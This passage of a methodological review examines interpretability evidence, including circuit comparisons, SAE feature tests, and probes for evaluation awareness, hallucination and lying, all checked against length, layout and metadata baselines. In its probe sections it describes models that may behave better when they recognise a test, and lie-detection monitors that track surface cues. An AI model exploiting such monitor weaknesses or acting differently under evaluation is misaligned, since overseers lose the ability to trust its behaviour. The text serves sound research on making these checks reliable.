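Circuits can also agree because of the rule used to compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, keeping the proof rules fixed and randomising the names and irrelevant premises. They then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

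Sheng and Fu ranked each model's attention heads by the number of circuit connections that pass through them, and compared the ten highest. Many heads had equal counts, so the overlap between the two models depended on how ties were broken. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.666 when the program filled the remaining places in the order in which it listed the heads, which would suggest that the models use largely the same heads. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

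A fixed rule for breaking ties can make two models appear to agree on particular heads when they only share the same tie. Suppose 50 heads tie for first place in both models. If the program always takes the first ten on its list, the two selections are identical and the overlap is 1. If it draws ten at random for each model, the selections share two heads on average, and the overlap is about 0.11.

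Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, which is at chance level, since a random draw that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155. Two extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size at 75% sparsity gave 0.75–0.77. An overlap figure therefore means little without its random baseline, which depends on how many items each circuit contains and how many there are to choose from.

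Relative circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning by the share of components in the model's circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction, and when they represented each head's query and key inputs separately instead of together. With one extraction method, however, it changed when they raised the permitted loss of performance from 0.04 to 0.08, so researchers have to specify the cut-off even when they make claims only about size.

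They also compared proofs that need one rule with proofs that combine several. In the sparse model, they removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its parts. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. Unlike the frequency-specific connections, these components matter mainly for the inputs used to find them.

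It is less certain how specific these components are, because the results varied between tasks when the researchers compared some of them with others of the same type, layer and importance. The experiment also holds the style of the text fixed but not its length, since combined proofs have longer goals and answers than single-rule proofs.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the cut-off, the treatment of ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

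### Inserting the characteristic words of reasoning

The opposite design removes the property of interest and adds only what usually accompanies it, such as the words "wait", "let" and "therefore" in written reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses this design to test SAE features that appear to detect reasoning. For many of these features, 30 tokens account for more than half of the activation.

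The researchers took passages of written reasoning and passages of general web text, all 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's maximum value in each passage and selected the 100 features that best separated the two sets. Using passages of equal length removes the advantage that longer texts have under max pooling. But the selection doesn't control for topic. One of the two reasoning collections consists of solutions to maths problems, so some of the selected features may respond to mathematics rather than to reasoning.

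For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They inserted three of these tokens, or a few short phrases, into web passages and compared the feature's values on the altered and unaltered passages. They measured the effect as a standardised mean difference. An effect of 0.8 or more counts as large, 0.5–0.8 as medium, 0.2–0.5 as small, and anything less as negligible. The table shows how many of the selected features fell into each group when the reasoning text was mathematical.

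| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, inserting tokens activated 45–90% of the features counting small effects, and 23–66% counting only large ones. With a small effect of 0.2, a random altered passage would have a higher value than a random unaltered one only about 56% of the time, assuming normal distributions. In the two Gemma 2 models, 43–56% of the features responded, but no more than 8% had a large effect.

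The researchers tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and used the best result for each feature. Taking the best of eight makes a positive finding more likely, but noise alone would rarely produce an effect of 0.2. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error is about 0.06, so 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

More seriously, the researchers don't describe a control in which they insert unrelated tokens. In the one combination for which they compare methods, placing the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for about 70% of features. Activations near the start of a text are often unusual, and any out-of-place word might disturb them. Inserting three random words at the same position would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of words.

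The tokens also don't fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the mean feature value was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, closing only 36% of the gap. A few features with very large values dominate the mean, and context also seems to matter for more typical features.

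### Features that survive the insertion test

Between 10% and 55% of the selected features hardly responded to inserted tokens. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each of 248 such features detects, then to write non-reasoning passages that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning passages that should not activate it. A non-reasoning passage counted against a feature if it raised the activation to at least half of the feature's highest value on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 tested in three other models.

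The counterexamples show what some of these features respond to. One feature is active on text that gives a purpose and then a sequence of steps. It responds to a plan for describing how an image-captioning system works, but also to advice for hikers on crossing a mountain pass. Another responds to "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including instructions for packing china.

This procedure has no check like the two-rule task that Makou and colleagues used to test their method. Gemini could write up to 50 passages of each type per feature, so it might have found counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would show how often such features fail. The standard is also strict, because a feature that tracks planning steps arguably represents part of reasoning even if it is also active on advice for hikers.

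Another result doesn't depend on the counterexamples. The researchers selected the 100 best features for the maths solutions and, separately, the 100 best for a collection of general questions with written reasoning. In the six comparisons they report, only 11 to 32 features appeared on both lists. A feature that detects reasoning in general should appear on both, so most of the selected features depend on the kind of text.

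SAEs might favour characteristic words because a sparsity penalty removes less of a vector concentrated in one direction than of a vector spread across many dimensions. Suppose a reasoning passage adds a vector of length 1 along one fixed direction for a word like "wait", and another vector of length about 1 whose direction varies randomly among 100 dimensions. The second vector has a typical value of 0.1 in each dimension. If the SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from the size of every value and sets anything smaller to zero, the word's vector keeps a length of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length, while the second vector keeps about 1% of its squared length.

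This shows how an SAE could lose a varied signal and keep a simple one. But the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it can't establish this. The experiments also leave open whether a model represents reasoning across many features together. Nearly all of them test models reading short passages. In one small test, the researchers amplified three of the features, one at a time, while Gemma-3-12B worked through maths and science problems. Its accuracy never rose and usually fell.

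### The same sentence in two scripts

Comparisons between languages usually change the alphabet, the vocabulary and the number of tokens together. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) separates some of these using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the words and meaning stay the same. Both forms also occur naturally. Earlier work had found that converting other languages to Latin letters activates mostly different features, but models rarely see such text, so its unfamiliarity could have contributed.

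Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. At each of the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, he recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The table shows the average overlap across layers, calculated the same way as for circuits. The last column converts this overlap into a number of shared features, assuming each text has 22 active features, which is about the average at layer 31.

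| Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script affects the features less than rewording the sentence. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet they have far more features in common than two unrelated sentences. The unrelated sentences are an essential baseline because they show how much overlap comes from general properties of text, such as ending in a full stop.

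Token counts could still have affected the script result. The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45.0 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, even though they contain the same words. Karne checked whether sentences whose two versions differed more in token count had less overlap. The correlation was −0.17, so the difference in token count explains about 3% of the variation in overlap. The difference had no detectable relation to the number of active features.

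The effect on the average is probably just as small. If overlap has a standard deviation of 0.05 across sentences, a correlation of −0.17 means that removing the average difference in token count would raise the overlap from 0.73 to about 0.74. The comparison also uses features at a single token, which don't accumulate as a text gets longer, unlike a count of distinct features over the whole text. Differences in length therefore don't undermine the finding that script has a mild effect on the active features.

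Karne found the same ranking of script, wording and language when averaging over tokens, and the same general pattern in smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation can't rule out every effect of tokenisation, because the two scripts use different tokens even when the number of tokens is the same. But using different tokens is part of changing the script, so removing their influence would remove some of the effect under study.

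### Features that miss the rarer script

A second experiment tested whether features labelled with a topic, such as "Olympic athletes", respond to that topic however it is written. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then recorded how often those features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
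|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison of Serbian with English and Russian has a selection problem like the one in Sin and colleagues' study of lower-resource languages. Features chosen because they respond to English and Russian texts have an advantage on other texts in those languages. Karne acknowledges this and treats the absolute gaps as upper limits.

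The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids the problem because neither Serbian version was used to select features. At layer 53, the features miss the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, even though Russian, one of the languages used for selection, is also written in Cyrillic. Vocabulary and translation quality can't explain this difference, because the words are identical in both versions.

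Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. This fits estimates of how common the two scripts are online, but he had no access to the training data. The check on token counts is also inconclusive, because it used the overlap of whole feature sets averaged over all layers, while the difference in misses is close to zero at layer 16 and largest at layer 53. Repeating the check on the misses at layer 53 would be more direct. If scarce training text leads the tokeniser to split Cyrillic words into more pieces, scarcity could affect the features partly through token count.

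### Matching the size of an edit

When researchers edit an input to see which features respond, the size of the edit can confound the results. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* examines this problem in models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Researchers can directly measure the size of an edit to an EEG recording, unlike the size of an edit to a sentence.

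The researchers removed the alpha band (8–12 cycles per second) from each recording and measured how much the firing rates of the SAE features changed on average. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 cycles per second. They did this for 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth. Removing alpha had 7.33 times the effect of removing the control band, which could suggest that the features represent alpha rhythms.

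EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies. Depending on the dataset, removing alpha changed the recording 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the control band, and took out 12 to 57 times as much energy. The researchers therefore weakened the larger edit in each recording until both edits changed the signal by the same amount. In one dataset, this meant removing only about 12% of the alpha rhythm's amplitude in a typical recording. They also tried keeping both edits at full strength and dividing each response by the size of its edit.

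| Comparison | Alpha effect divided by control effect | Combinations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bands removed completely | 7.33 | 27 of 27 |
| Edits matched on change in the signal | 1.42 | 19 of 27 |
| Responses divided by change in the signal | 1.32 | 17 of 27 |
| Responses divided by energy removed | 0.28 | 0 of 27 |

An example shows why the last result is reversed. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude. Suppose the alpha rhythm has amplitude 8, the control rhythm has amplitude 1, and the features respond only to how much the signal changes, regardless of frequency. Removing each rhythm gives responses of 8 and 1, a ratio of 8. Dividing by the change in the signal gives a ratio of 1, as it should for features with no preference. Dividing by energy gives 8/64 for alpha and 1/1 for the control, a ratio of 0.125. The features would appear to prefer the control band only because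 the divisor grows faster than the response.

The researcher faces the same choice when matching the edits themselves, because a partial edit of alpha can match the control's change in signal or its change in energy, but not both. Reducing alpha from 8 to 7 changes the signal by 1, as the control does, but removes 64 − 49 = 15 units of energy, compared with 1 for the control. Reducing alpha only to about 7.94 removes 1 unit of energy but changes the signal by 0.06, so the response would be about a sixteenth of the control's.

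Removing both bands completely shows which band matters more in natural recordings, where alpha is strong. Matching on the change in the signal is better for testing whether features respond to alpha in particular, because it shows whether they react more to a change in alpha than to another equally large disturbance. With this matching, most of the original contrast disappears, but some remains.

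The remaining contrast averaged 1.81 and 1.41 in the two models trained on EEG, and 1.02 in a model trained on images, which received the recordings as pictures. We would expect this difference if training on brain signals produced some sensitivity to alpha. However, the image model's SAE also had a different number of features, and the experiment included only one control band, so a third band might have had as much effect as alpha.

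Features chosen for their response to alpha don't behave like simple alpha detectors. On unedited recordings, their activity had an average correlation of −0.07 with the strength of the alpha rhythm. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other features that were equally active.

The effect of edit size on SAE studies of language models is unknown. The problem would be harder there because edit size could mean the number of tokens changed, the distance the activations move, or the change in the model's predictions. In the token-insertion experiment, inserting three unrelated words would add as many tokens as inserting the words characteristic of reasoning, but it could move the activations a different distance.

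## Probes tested again with length, format and surface baselines

A probe can score well by detecting length or another surface cue instead of its target. To check for this, a researcher can train a second classifier on the cue alone and compare the two scores, or remove the cue and test the probe again. Researchers have run some of these checks on probes for three common targets: whether a prompt is a test, whether an answer is made up, and whether the model is lying.

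### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. Earlier researchers trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, and took high accuracy as evidence of this awareness. But benchmark questions also have a characteristic length and layout, which could explain the probes' accuracy.

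In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) started with benchmark questions with a median length of 248 characters and user requests with a median of 113. To match their lengths, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per group. Linear probes on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the separation didn't depend on length.

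Devbunova next separated the prompts' layout from their origin. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without labelling them as tests. For informal prompts from an evaluation, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in the MuTual benchmark. The table shows the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

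| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responds to the layout of a prompt. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe isn't responding to formality. Some early rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

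Whether the 94.5% is a mistake depends on what the probe should detect. The labels record where a prompt came from, but a model can only judge how the prompt looks. A question with four lettered options reasonably suggests a test, whoever wrote the original request, and the first line of a casual dialogue gives little sign of one. A model that inferred its situation perfectly from the prompt might therefore make the same "errors" as the probe. The result shows that accuracy on the usual data can't distinguish recognising a test from recognising a layout. It doesn't show that the model lacks evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim it does.

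Devbunova takes the second probe's success as evidence that a probe can learn the context once layout no longer reveals it. This evidence is weak because each of the four groups of prompts has its own source, and the probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's rewriting style, or used length, since the dialogue openings are shorter than the other prompts. When Devbunova tried 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, both probes classified every one as ordinary use. A probe that detected test prompts in general should arguably have flagged some of them, although a bare request for harmful help can also look like a real user's.

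### Answer length as a hallucination detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well answer length predicts hallucinations (fluent answers that are false or unsupported) compared with established detectors. These detectors are formulas that need no training on labelled answers, so the results apply only indirectly to trained probes. Two of them use the model's hidden states. EigenScore measures how much these states differ across several sampled answers, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions they span.

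The researchers collected answers from two models on three sets of factual questions, using prompts with five worked examples. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one (0.5 for guessing).

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore (hidden states) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
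| Effective rank (hidden states) | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between samples) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

In each model, at least one measure of length matches or beats both detectors based on hidden states, but none beats the best detector overall. The best length measure differs between the models, and choosing it after seeing the results slightly favours length.

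EigenScore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, and *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that such methods may mainly detect length. The correlations alone can't establish this. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, we can estimate how well EigenScore would do among answers of equal length. In Mistral, its AUROC would fall to between 0.51 and 0.55, depending on whether the correlation refers to the length of one answer or the mean length of ten. In Llama, it would still be between 0.63 and 0.70. EigenScore may therefore plausibly be detecting mainly length in Mistral but probably isn't in Llama, even though the correlations are similar.

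The labels can also depend on length. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and marked an answer as wrong if the overlap was too low. Answers of more than 100 tokens always failed this test, whether or not they were true. On one set of questions, with Mistral and no worked examples, EigenScore reached 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini labels are better, but they may also depend on length because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so a detector based on length may partly be detecting refusals.

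### When longer answers have more room for errors

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores with a plain token count, using Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on four tasks. The table gives average AUROCs for the token count, EigenScore, and claim-conditioned probability, which is based on whether the model's alternative word choices would change a claim's meaning.

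| Task | Token count | EigenScore | Claim-conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and summaries based on a supplied text | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Short factual answers | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Long factual answers | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Refusing questions about things that don't exist | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

EigenScore never beats the token count. Claim-conditioned probability beats the token count by 3 to 13 points on three tasks but does worse on the first task. Length is therefore a strong baseline on some tasks and useless on others.

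Agnimo and colleagues examined length more closely only on the first task, because response lengths vary most there. They divided the responses into five equal groups by length. In Llama-2-13B, 27% of responses in the shortest group contained a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest. Across all of this model's responses, the token count had an AUROC of 0.75, the highest of any score. Within the groups, its average AUROC was only 0.54–0.57.

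Some of this increase follows from the definition of the label. Human annotators marked unsupported passages, and a response counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one. A longer response has more chances to contain one. If every token carried the same risk, an increase from 27% to 85% would require responses about six times as long. In that case, writing more would itself produce more responses with an error, and length wouldn't be a sign of some other problem. A study of whether the model detects its own errors would do better to label individual sentences.

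The performance of the other scores varied by model. Claim-conditioned probability and the probability of the whole response stayed informative at every length in Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64–0.75, but were near or below chance in both Llama models. An attention-based score improved with length in Llama-2-13B, from 0.50 to 0.77, but showed no such trend in Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that the scores do not depend on length in a consistent way.

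This doesn't contradict *The Illusion of Progress*, because a score can carry information beyond length and still do worse than length alone, as every score did on this task in Llama-2-13B. The detailed analysis also covers only one of the four tasks. Length may matter just as much for questions about things that don't exist, where the token count reached 0.70, perhaps because a refusal and an invented description differ in length.

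### Scores with length removed

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested signals of whether a model's answer is correct, including a probe on the last token. The study covered five benchmarks and eight models, counting two Qwen3 models twice because they ran with and without written reasoning. Answers were graded by exact match, which almost entirely prevents the labels from depending on length.

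Shorter responses were more often correct. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, so a length baseline from one benchmark can't be used for another. Compared with length, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would look good on most of the multiple-choice sets but poor on most of the maths sets.

Althoubi then residualised the signals on length, using ranks instead of raw values, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.510. Length had therefore been masking some of the probe's signal, whereas the usual worry is that length supplies it. But 0.510 is close to guessing, so there was very little signal to mask. Reversing the raw score would have given 0.534, so the probe was slightly more informative before the correction, though in the wrong direction. Althoubi doesn't say which model and benchmark these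 figures describe.

Althoubi also trained a classifier that combined six signals, including the probe and length, and the probe had more weight than length in all eight models. This suggests that the probe adds information, but Althoubi fitted both the probe and the classifier on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the probe's value.

The correction had a much larger effect on a count of hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B on a set of maths problems, fewer hedges predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after residualising. Althoubi concludes that the hedge count is only a proxy for length.

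Length probably explains most of the signal, but the residuals may exaggerate how much. Dividing the number of hedges by length still left an AUROC of 0.611. In Gemma-3-12B, residualising lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, whereas a signal that adds nothing beyond length should end up near 0.5.

One possible explanation is that most of Gemma's answers contain no hedges. Suppose the fitted line predicts 0.1 hedges for a short answer and 0.3 for a long one. If neither contains a hedge, their residuals are −0.1 and −0.3, so the long one appears to hedge less than expected and ranks as more trustworthy. The residual would therefore rank the answers without hedges by length, longest first, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Ranking the shortest answers first predicted correctness in this model with an AUROC of 0.893 on the maths problems, so ranking the longest first would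 give 0.107, not far from the 0.148 observed. Comparing hedge counts among answers of similar length would avoid this.

### Honest falsehoods

Researchers usually create training data for lie-detection probes by telling the model to be dishonest or to play a character with a reason to lie, so the probe can learn to recognise the instruction or the scene rather than the lie itself. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B on responses that resemble these lies but don't try to fool anyone. One probe was trained with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other with role-play scenarios.

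Both probes flagged 87–100% of responses as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting lines as an actor. The recited lines were the lies from the original role-play data, such as a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. When the model paraphrased or translated such lies, the probes flagged less than 36% of responses.

The lie means the same thing in all three cases, so its meaning alone can't trigger the probes. The exact wording might trigger them, since a recital keeps it and a translation doesn't. The framing might also matter, because the model plays a character in the recital but works as a translator or writing assistant in the other cases. Having the model recite the lines in Spanish would separate wording from framing.

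The probe trained on role-play had a false-positive rate of 96% on responses in the voice of a medieval peasant, compared with 4% for the other probe. Two probes with the same stated purpose can therefore respond to very different things. Some of the flagged responses are plainly false, so the tests with sarcasm and wrong answers don't distinguish a probe that responds to surface cues from one that detects falsehood regardless of intent.

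### The same answers under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count role-played falsehoods as lies, because they contradict what the model says by default. Flagging a flat-earther's claims is therefore a success in their study, while flagging a medieval peasant's is an error in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The two studies are easier to reconcile on the question of what changes a probe's score.

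The researchers collected 8,916 responses to yes/no questions from three models. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. The system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) perfectly predicts the label in this dataset, so a rule based only on that prompt would have an AUROC of 1. To remove this cue, they placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.5.

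They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and the choice was between a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong sum in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A higher AUROC means the probe more often ranks true answers above false ones.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
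|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

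With the original prompts, five of these six probes look about equally good. When both answers are given the same prompt, three barely change and two fall below chance. The probe in the fourth row probably did well on this test because its training data also used the same prompt for true and false replies.

A probe that scores below 0.5 usually ranks the false answer above the true one, which losing a cue can't explain. Under the character's prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and conflicts with the model's assigned role, so a probe that relies on likelihood or fit with the role will get the order wrong. The scores in the second column therefore don't measure how well a probe would do without these cues.

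The first two rows use the same kinds of training data as the probes Gupta and colleagues tested. Gupta and colleagues found more false positives for the role-play probe on every set of responses, but it ranks true and false answers under one prompt better than the other probe does. Both results can hold if role-play raises the probe's scores for all answers, true or false, by about the same amount. A false-positive rate at a fixed cut-off can't distinguish such a shift from a failure to separate true answers from false ones, so a study should also report AUROC within each kind of prompt.

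The researchers built the probe in the last row themselves and designed its training data so that obeying the prompt often means giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the last test mostly confirms that this design worked. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

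### Which baselines to report

A comparison between probes needs at least three simple competitors, each trained and tested on the same examples as the probe.

The first baseline uses only length in tokens and should allow for a nonlinear relation to the label. Comparing length alone with length plus the probe is more informative than checking whether the probe beats length, because two equally accurate signals can carry different information. If length and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.70 and are independent within each class, combining them gives about 0.77. Althoubi argues that a signal that doesn't beat length hasn't been shown to measure anything else, which is a sensible warning but too strict as a test.

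The second baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which receives each word's count but not the word order. It would probably separate Devbunova's benchmark questions from user requests very well, since lettered options show up in the counts. None of these studies reports this baseline for its probes.

A bag-of-words classifier trained on a probe's training data shows whether shared vocabulary could explain the probe's success on new kinds of text. Training the classifier on part of the new text instead shows whether true and false answers there differ in wording. The answers collected by von Klinski and colleagues probably do, because a conspiracy theorist and a helpful assistant write differently. A probe trained on simple facts about cities and translations couldn't have learned those differences, so only a classifier trained on the same facts would be a fair comparison.

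The third uses metadata, which is what the researcher knows about an example without reading it, such as its source, its system prompt and the model that wrote it. If metadata predict the label perfectly, no score on that dataset can show that a probe detects anything else. The researcher then has to write new examples, as von Klinski and colleagues did by swapping the prompts, or test the probe on a source it wasn't trained on.

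These baselines have to be simple. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe, including one that detects exactly what its designer intended. Shuffling the labels doesn't replace these baselines, because a probe that detects only length would pass that test. Gupta and colleagues also recommend negative controls, examples that share the surface cues but lack the property being probed. These are especially useful when researchers can't list every cue in advance.

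## Null models: random networks, random dictionaries, shuffled labels and random directions

A null model can account for many cues at once, provided that it preserves them, whereas a length-only baseline tests one cue that the researcher has thought of. Researchers have built nulls for interpretability by randomising the network, the SAE, the labels, or the direction of an intervention.

### Networks with random weights

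In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the model having learned anything. To score each feature, they had one model describe it and a second model use that description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate it.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each.

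| Version | What stays | What becomes random |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Architecture and tokeniser | All weights, at their values before training |
| Re-randomised | Also the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | All weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Also the trained input and output vectors of each token | All other weights |
| Noise control | All trained weights | Each token's input vector, redrawn at every occurrence |

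In many settings, the three random networks scored about as well as the trained one, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a clear difference, one in a one-layer language model and the other in chess-playing models.

The noise control suggests that random networks score so well because they represent each word consistently. Every occurrence of "papers" starts from the same vector, and the random layers transform it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can devote a feature to the word and a judge can easily predict where that feature is active. Redrawing the vector at every occurrence removes this consistency, and the scores collapse even though the trained weights are intact. Random layers may also create some sparse structure. In a toy experiment,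 random two-layer MLPs produced outputs that an SAE could represent with few features, almost regardless of the input.

Token entropy still separates the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread across the distinct tokens in its top examples. The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the activation, and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. It isn't enough by itself, because the noise control has high entropy too. Only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning they activated on many different words in a way the judge could predict.

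The scale of the weights also matters. The networks re-randomised with the trained means and variances resembled the trained model more closely than the Step 0 version did, particularly in the summed size of the feature values. Heap and colleagues suggest that weight norms change a lot during training, so a researcher who uses the Step 0 weights as a null could mistake a change in scale for something the model has learned.

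A random network would be a useful null for comparing two sets of inputs, since it leaves their lengths, tokens and word order unchanged. If hard questions activate more distinct features than easy ones even in a random network, that excess can't come from reasoning. Heap and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison. Random networks probably don't have massive activations, so the null wouldn't account for differences due to them.

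### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they froze the decoder, which holds the feature directions, at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

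The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active features per token and three training seeds. The editing score averages how often swapping feature values changes the intended fact about a subject, such as a city's country, and how well the swap preserves other facts about the subject.

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature probing | Editing |
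|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 88% on automated interpretability and the trained SAE scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches the trained SAE on every test. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. The trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two models.

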